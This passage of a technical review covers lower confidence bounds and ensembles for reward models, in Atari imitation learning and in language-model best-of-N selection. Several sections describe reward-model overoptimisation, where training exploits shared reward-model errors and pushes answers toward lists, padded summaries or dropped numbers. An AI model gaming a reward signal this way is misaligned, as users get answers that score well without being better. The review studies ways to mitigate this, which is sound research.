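*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* includes one Atari game, Boxing. Its method trains a policy to maximise a mix of average return and CVaR over a Bayesian REX posterior, which is inferred from three preferences between recordings of a barely trained agent. The reward has three hand-chosen features: hitting the opponent, getting hit and staying away. The mean reward gives a high weight to hitting and doesn't account for the risk of getting hit. The cautious policy landed on average 23.9 more hits than it took, while none of the five other methods exceeded 1.7. This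 result is for the best of the mixtures tried, over three training runs. It shows that caution can help in training a policy, but doesn't test whether a bound ranks finished policies correctly.

Two other experiments in the same paper show when such caution works. In one, a simulated robot collects rubbish in a white area and should keep out of the grey area around it. Being in the white area correlated with preferred behaviour in the three labelled pairs, so the mean reward gives it about as much weight as collecting rubbish. The agent trained on that reward picked up only 1.6 pieces per episode. Many of the sampled rewards give the white area a negative weight, so the cautious agent could not do well just by staying there, and it picked up 8.4 pieces per episode.

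In the other experiment, a robot arm reaches for a target, and the demonstrations never enter one region whose value is uncertain. The sampled weights for that region range from −1 to +1, but their mean happens to be positive. The agent trained on the mean reward spent 13.5 steps per episode in the region, compared with 1.7 for the cautious agent, which also spent slightly longer at the target. In both experiments the sampled weights for the misleading feature vary, whereas in Seaquest nearly all the samples rate No-Op too highly.

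Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a quantile to decide when a robot has seen enough demonstrations. They measure normalised regret:

[V(best, R) − V(π, R)] / [V(best, R) − V(random, R)]

If the best policy earns 10, a random policy 2 and the robot's policy 8, the normalised regret is (10 − 8)/(10 − 2), or 0.25. Multiplying the reward by ten or adding a constant to every return leaves this ratio unchanged, so it doesn't depend on the reward's scale or zero point, as bounds on raw returns do. As in ActiveVaR, the robot assesses the best policy under the MAP reward after each new demonstration. It stops asking for demonstrations when the 95th percentile of that policy's normalised regret over the sampled rewards falls below a chosen limit.

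In 5-by-5 grid worlds, the bound held in almost every trial and came close to zero after five or six demonstrations. Trinh and colleagues also tested the stopping rule on driving, a lunar lander and a robot avoiding lava. They compared it with two simpler rules. Stopping when the policy no longer changed was significantly less accurate about when the robot had learned enough. Stopping when the policy reproduced a set of held-out demonstrations was about as accurate as the regret bound but needed more demonstrations. The robot stopped too early in less than 5 per cent of cases as long as fewer than about 20 per cent of the demonstrations were suboptimal.

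In a study with 11 people, the regret bound needed demonstrations in 22 per cent of the states in a grid world and 25 per cent in driving, while the simpler rules needed them in 45 to 69 per cent. Participants rated the resulting policies slightly higher on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The policy being assessed in these tests was optimised for a reward from the same posterior, like the overrated agent in Beam Rider. The bounds mostly held anyway, so optimising against a posterior doesn't by itself make a bound fail. The robot's features were those in the demonstrator's reward, whereas the Atari features came from a network trained on 12 recordings. Trinh and colleagues also judged one policy at a time against a fixed limit, which requires a valid bound but not a correct ranking of several candidates.

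## Lower bounds on reward models for language models

Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, so developers of language models infer one from preferences. People choose between two answers to the same prompt, and developers use the Bradley-Terry formula to fit a network, called the reward model, to those choices. The reward model's score for an answer takes the place of an episode's return. Developers then either train the language model to write answers that score highly or leave it unchanged and use the reward model to choose among its answers.

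Choosing among answers is closer to ranking finished policies. In best-of-N selection, a program samples N answers to a prompt, scores each one and returns the answer with the highest score. The pessimistic version returns the answer with the highest lower confidence bound:

best-of-N: the answer a that maximises r̂(s, a)

pessimistic best-of-N: the answer a that maximises L(s, a)

Here s is the prompt, r̂ is the fitted reward model and L is a lower bound on the answer's true reward.

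The optimizer's curse is a bigger problem here than in the Atari tests because the number of candidates, N, can run into the thousands, while the Atari tests compared at most seven policies per game. The task is simpler in other ways. Each candidate is one finished text, so there is no average over episodes to estimate, and with a linear reward model the answer's features φ(s, a) replace the expected feature counts. But there is no game score to check the result against, so most experimenters check it with a larger reward model.

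### Ensembles with a cautious score

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled pairs of answers that a much smaller language model had written to 46,000 prompts. In one version of the data, they made 25 per cent of the labels wrong, because human annotators disagree about that often. They then trained five small reward models on the same labels, varying only the random seed, and combined the five scores R₁ to R₅ in two cautious ways:

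worst case: min over i of Rᵢ(s, a)

uncertainty-weighted: average of Rᵢ(s, a) − λ × variance of Rᵢ(s, a)

For example, suppose three reward models score one answer 1, 1 and 4, and all three score another answer 1.5. The first answer has the higher plain average, 2 against 1.5. But its worst-case score and its weighted score with λ = 0.5 are both 1, so the second answer ranks higher on both cautious measures. If all three models had overrated the first answer at 4, it would have ranked higher on every measure.

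Coste and colleagues sampled up to 12,500 answers per prompt and scored the selected ones with the gold model. With clean labels, both cautious scores and the plain average did up to about 30 per cent better than a typical single reward model. With noisy labels, the gain was up to about 75 per cent, but the plain average overoptimised, so the gold-model scores of its selected answers fell beyond some N. The cautious scores did not show this decline. The percentages are hard to interpret because a reward score has no natural zero.

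They also trained the language model on these scores with proximal policy optimisation. The cautious scores alone reduced overoptimisation but did not stop it. Adding a small penalty, with a weight of 0.01, for moving away from the original model stopped it without notably reducing performance. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, and performance suffered.

### Errors that every member shares

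Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using human preference labels. They pretrained T5, a language model, from scratch five times at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each resulting model five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. A pretrain ensemble combines five reward models from different pretraining runs, while a finetune ensemble combines five from the same run.

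As in the Atari ensemble, the five models have no common zero point, because each can add its own constant to the scores of all the answers to a prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues added a term to the training objective that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero, instead of subtracting a baseline.

The 25 models had almost the same accuracy on held-out labels but disagreed much more about which answer was best. On TL;DR, a task of summarizing online posts, two of the largest models from different pretraining runs chose the same summary out of 64 only 26 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for two models from the same run.

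The results also show the optimizer's curse. Choosing the best of 64 summaries instead of sampling one raised the average score from 0.67 to 2.88 when scored by the model that made the selection. When scored by models from other pretraining runs, the same summaries averaged only 2.35, so about a quarter of the apparent gain disappeared.

The table shows how often a larger T5 model preferred the selected answer to an ordinary one from the same language model. The second task, Helpfulness, consists of conversations with an assistant. All the figures are for the largest reward models.

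| Score | TL;DR, pretrain ensemble | TL;DR, finetune ensemble | Helpfulness, pretrain ensemble | Helpfulness, finetune ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| average | 90.0% | 87.3% | 81.6% | 80.5% |
| median | 88.9% | 86.7% | 79.8% | 79.0% |
| average minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 87.2% | 79.7% | 78.8% |
| minimum | 88.3% | 86.8% | 79.2% | 78.8% |

A single reward model reached 85.3 per cent on TL;DR and 77.9 per cent on Helpfulness. Every ensemble did better, and the plain average scored highest in all four columns. The benefit therefore came from combining models rather than penalising disagreement. The cautious scores were slightly better only on TL;DR with smaller reward models.

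The judge agreed with the human labels on only 79.5 per cent of TL;DR pairs and 71.5 per cent of Helpfulness pairs, and it was trained on the same labels as the models it judged. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with PaLM 2, a different language model that had not been trained on those labels. The ensembles still beat single models. But when the researchers trained the language model on the rewards instead of using the rewards to select answers, PaLM 2's ratings showed more cases than the first judge's in which further training made the answers worse.

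They then looked for habits that training had exaggerated. Lists made up about 8 per cent of the Helpfulness answers in the preference data, but roughly half of the answers after training on the ensemble's average. Summaries of online posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. In a third task, which rewarded factual accuracy, news summaries became shorter and left out numbers. In each case, the individual reward models encouraged the same habit as the ensemble.

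A penalty for disagreement can't prevent errors that the models share, as with the idle policy in Seaquest. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves answers far from the labelled examples, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They expect the same weakness in other methods that ignore distance from the training data, such as Monte Carlo dropout.

### A confidence bound for each answer

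Instead of training several networks, one can keep every set of weights that lies close enough to the fitted one. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) applied this kind of pessimism to rewards learned from comparisons. In a linear reward model with weights θ, the pessimistic score of an answer is

L(s, a) = min over θ in C of θ·φ(s, a)

where C is a region around the fitted weights θ̂ that should contain the true weights. C extends furthest in the directions about which the labels contain least information.

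Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, use the same idea for best-of-N. If C is an ellipsoid, the minimum has a simple formula:

L(s, a) = θ̂·φ(s, a) − q·√( φ(s, a)ᵀ S φ(s, a) / n )

Here n is the number of labelled pairs, S/n estimates the covariance of the fitted weights, and q sets how cautious the bound is. This is the Gaussian lower bound again, with an answer's features in place of a policy's feature counts. With q = 1.96, it is the lower end of a 95 per cent confidence interval. The bound is asymptotic, so its stated confidence is exact only as n grows without limit, whereas Zhu and colleagues mainly used bounds that hold for finite samples.

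Liu and colleagues prove that, on average, the chosen answer falls short of the best candidate by at most a constant times q/√n, so quadrupling the number of labels halves the bound. As in the general selection guarantee, the constant depends on how well the labels cover the best answers, not all answers.

This guarantee requires a much larger q than 1.96, because C has to contain all the true weights at once. For the 2,048 weights in the experiment, q would have to be about 46 for C to contain them all 95 per cent of the time. If only the bounds for 128 answers to one prompt have to hold at once, a q of about 3.4 is enough.

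For the experiment, they fitted the last layer of a reward model to 42,306 comparisons by 1,500 people from 75 countries. Another language model then wrote 128 answers to each of 805 prompts. The table gives the average score of the selected answers according to a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model. The last two columns add a penalty for answers that differ from what the language model usually writes.

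| N | Best-of-N | Pessimistic best-of-N | Best-of-N with distance penalty | Pessimistic, with distance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 253.0 | 254.7 | 387.2 | 386.0 |
| 40 | 294.7 | 299.8 | 358.8 | 364.2 |
| 60 | 276.2 | 281.9 | 359.9 | 371.9 |
| 80 | 258.9 | 261.6 | 352.9 | 355.4 |
| 128 | 244.3 | 249.7 | 342.5 | 345.9 |

Across 20 comparisons, which include two other kinds of penalty, the pessimistic version scored higher in 17 and lower in three. The gains are small. Without a penalty, pessimism added between 2 and 6 points, or about 2 per cent at most. From N = 40 to N = 128, both versions lost about 50 points, so pessimism did almost nothing to stop the decline. The distance penalty added far more, between 64 and 134 points. The table of results has no margins of error, and the 20 comparisons are not independent because they share the same prompts and answers.

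Liu and colleagues also use their intervals to test whether one answer is better than another. In one example, two film reviews scored 0.494 and 0.472, and the 95 per cent interval for the difference ran from −1.138 to 1.183, so they called it a tie. They computed this interval by adding the variances of the two scores, reasoning that different language models had written the answers independently. But both scores come from the same fitted weights, so a more accurate interval would use the difference in features, as when certifying that one policy beats another. That interval could be much narrower for answers with similar features.

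### Why a larger sample can make answers worse

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, derive how the damage depends on N. Let ε be the reward model's typical error (the root mean square) on the answers that the language model usually writes. Let C measure how rare good answers are. If a good policy always gives one particular answer, and the language model writes this answer one time in ten, then C = 10. With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and a logarithm, the expected shortfall of best-of-N is at most about

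C/N + ε√N

The first term falls because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The second term rises because of rare answers. An answer that appears once in N samples can have an error of ε√N without pushing the typical error above ε. If ε = 0.01, a reward model that looks very accurate could still overrate a one-in-10,000 answer by a full point.

With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives 0.20 for N = 100, 0.33 for N = 1,000 and 1.0 for N = 10,000. Its lowest value is about 0.19, near N = 160. These numbers only illustrate the shape of the curve, but Huang and colleagues also prove that on some problems best-of-N gets worse in proportion to ε√N.

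Their alternative, called inference-time pessimism, doesn't always return the highest-scoring answer. It works as follows:

1. Sample N answers and score them.
2. Give each answer the weight max(0, (r̂(s, a) − λ)/β), where β sets the degree of caution and λ is chosen so that the weights average 1.
3. Sample new answers one at a time, accept each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted.

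Suppose 999 of 1,000 answers score 0.5 and one scores 1.0 by mistake. Best-of-N always returns that one. With β = 0.2, λ is about 0.30 and the misscored answer gets a weight of 3.5, compared with 1 for each of the others, so the method returns it about 0.35 per cent of the time. With a small enough β, the method would behave like best-of-N.

This procedure uses a single reward model and limits how much more often an answer can appear than it normally would from the language model. It does not estimate how uncertain the reward model is about a particular answer. The limit works because ε is the typical error on the language model's usual answers, so the reward model is most trustworthy there. The distance penalty in Liu and colleagues' experiment uses much the same idea.

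With the right β, the shortfall is at most about ε√C (about 0.03 in the example above), however large N is. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor. However, the right β depends on ε and C, which a developer usually doesn't know. Best-of-N can also come close to this bound if N is well tuned and the language model gives every good answer a reasonable probability.

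GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems whose answers can be checked without a second reward model. As N grew, the accuracy of best-of-N on these problems rose and then fell, while that of inference-time pessimism did not fall. Huang and colleagues take the reward model as given, whereas Hanneke and colleagues characterise which classes of reward functions a program can learn well enough to select good answers.

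### When people want different things

An Atari game has one true score, but people can want different answers to the same prompt. *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Lee, Sun and Liu, 2024) gives the example of someone asking what a star is. A scientifically minded reader may prefer an answer about plasma and gravity, while a five-year-old may prefer "a giant glowing ball in the sky". If college students supply the labels and preschool children use the model, more labels will narrow the posterior around the wrong reward.

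Lee and colleagues let the reward depend on features of the person as well as the answer, with one weight for each combination. With 38 personal features and 2,048 answer features, there would be 77,824 weights. They assume that a few underlying factors explain most of the differences between people. With three factors, the effective number of weights falls to 6,258. Their limit on the shortfall of a pessimistic policy is then about 3.5 times smaller than the one they derive from Zhu and colleagues' method, which doesn't use this structure. In their simulations and on a benchmark called PersonalLLM, the new policy came closer to the best one than the older pessimistic policy did.

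Liu and colleagues instead assume that people share one reward and differ only in how reliably they choose the better answer, so in effect each person has their own β in the Bradley-Terry formula. Their estimates suggest that people aged 55 to 64 label more reliably than the baseline age group, and that people who are unsure whether they have used a language model label less reliably. But a careful person with unusual tastes would also look unreliable in this model, because their choices often disagree with the shared reward. The model would then give their labels less influence, and the lower bound would be little evidence of how well an answer suits them.

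The spread between reward models can therefore come from either missing information or real disagreement among people. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) includes both. In one experiment, ten reward models differ because of how they were trained, and in another, three large language models stand in for a diverse population. More labels reduce the spread caused by missing information but not the spread caused by disagreement. A low quantile across people, unlike one across plausible rewards, protects the people who like an answer least.

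### Whether the estimated uncertainty matches the error

A lower bound is only as reliable as the uncertainty estimate used to compute it. Liu and colleagues tested their estimate in simulations with three reward weights and a known true reward. Their 95 per cent intervals contained the true reward between 92 and 95 per cent of the time. They generated the data from the same model they fitted, so the test doesn't show whether the intervals would be as accurate with human labels and 2,048 weights.

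Mathematics is a harder test because a program can check the final answer. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) studies process reward models, which estimate after each step of a solution how likely it is to end in a correct answer. The paper compares these estimates with how often the language model succeeded from that point. Without correction, the reward models consistently overestimated success, and the errors were larger for weaker language models and harder problems, such as those from the AIME competition. Recalibrating the reward models brought the average error close to zero. One reward model, which its developers had trained for robustness, was already fairly well calibrated.

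This kind of error matters for ranking when the candidates come from different language models. If the reward model overestimates weak models more than strong ones, it will make the two look closer in quality than they are and could reverse their order.

Lower variance in rewards is not evidence of higher quality either, because a language model that always gives mediocre answers would also have a low variance. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* penalized variance across its ten reward models during training. A separate reward model gave the resulting answers less variable rewards than answers from ordinary training. A developer worried about occasional very bad answers might value this.

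*RewardUQ* compares the accuracy and calibration of common methods for estimating uncertainty. The reward model's size and starting weights mattered most, and most earlier work could have benefited from different design choices. Eisenstein and colleagues' results also show that starting weights matter, since reward models from different pretraining runs made more varied errors than those from the same run. Changing the underlying network may therefore improve a lower bound's reliability more than changing the penalty formula.
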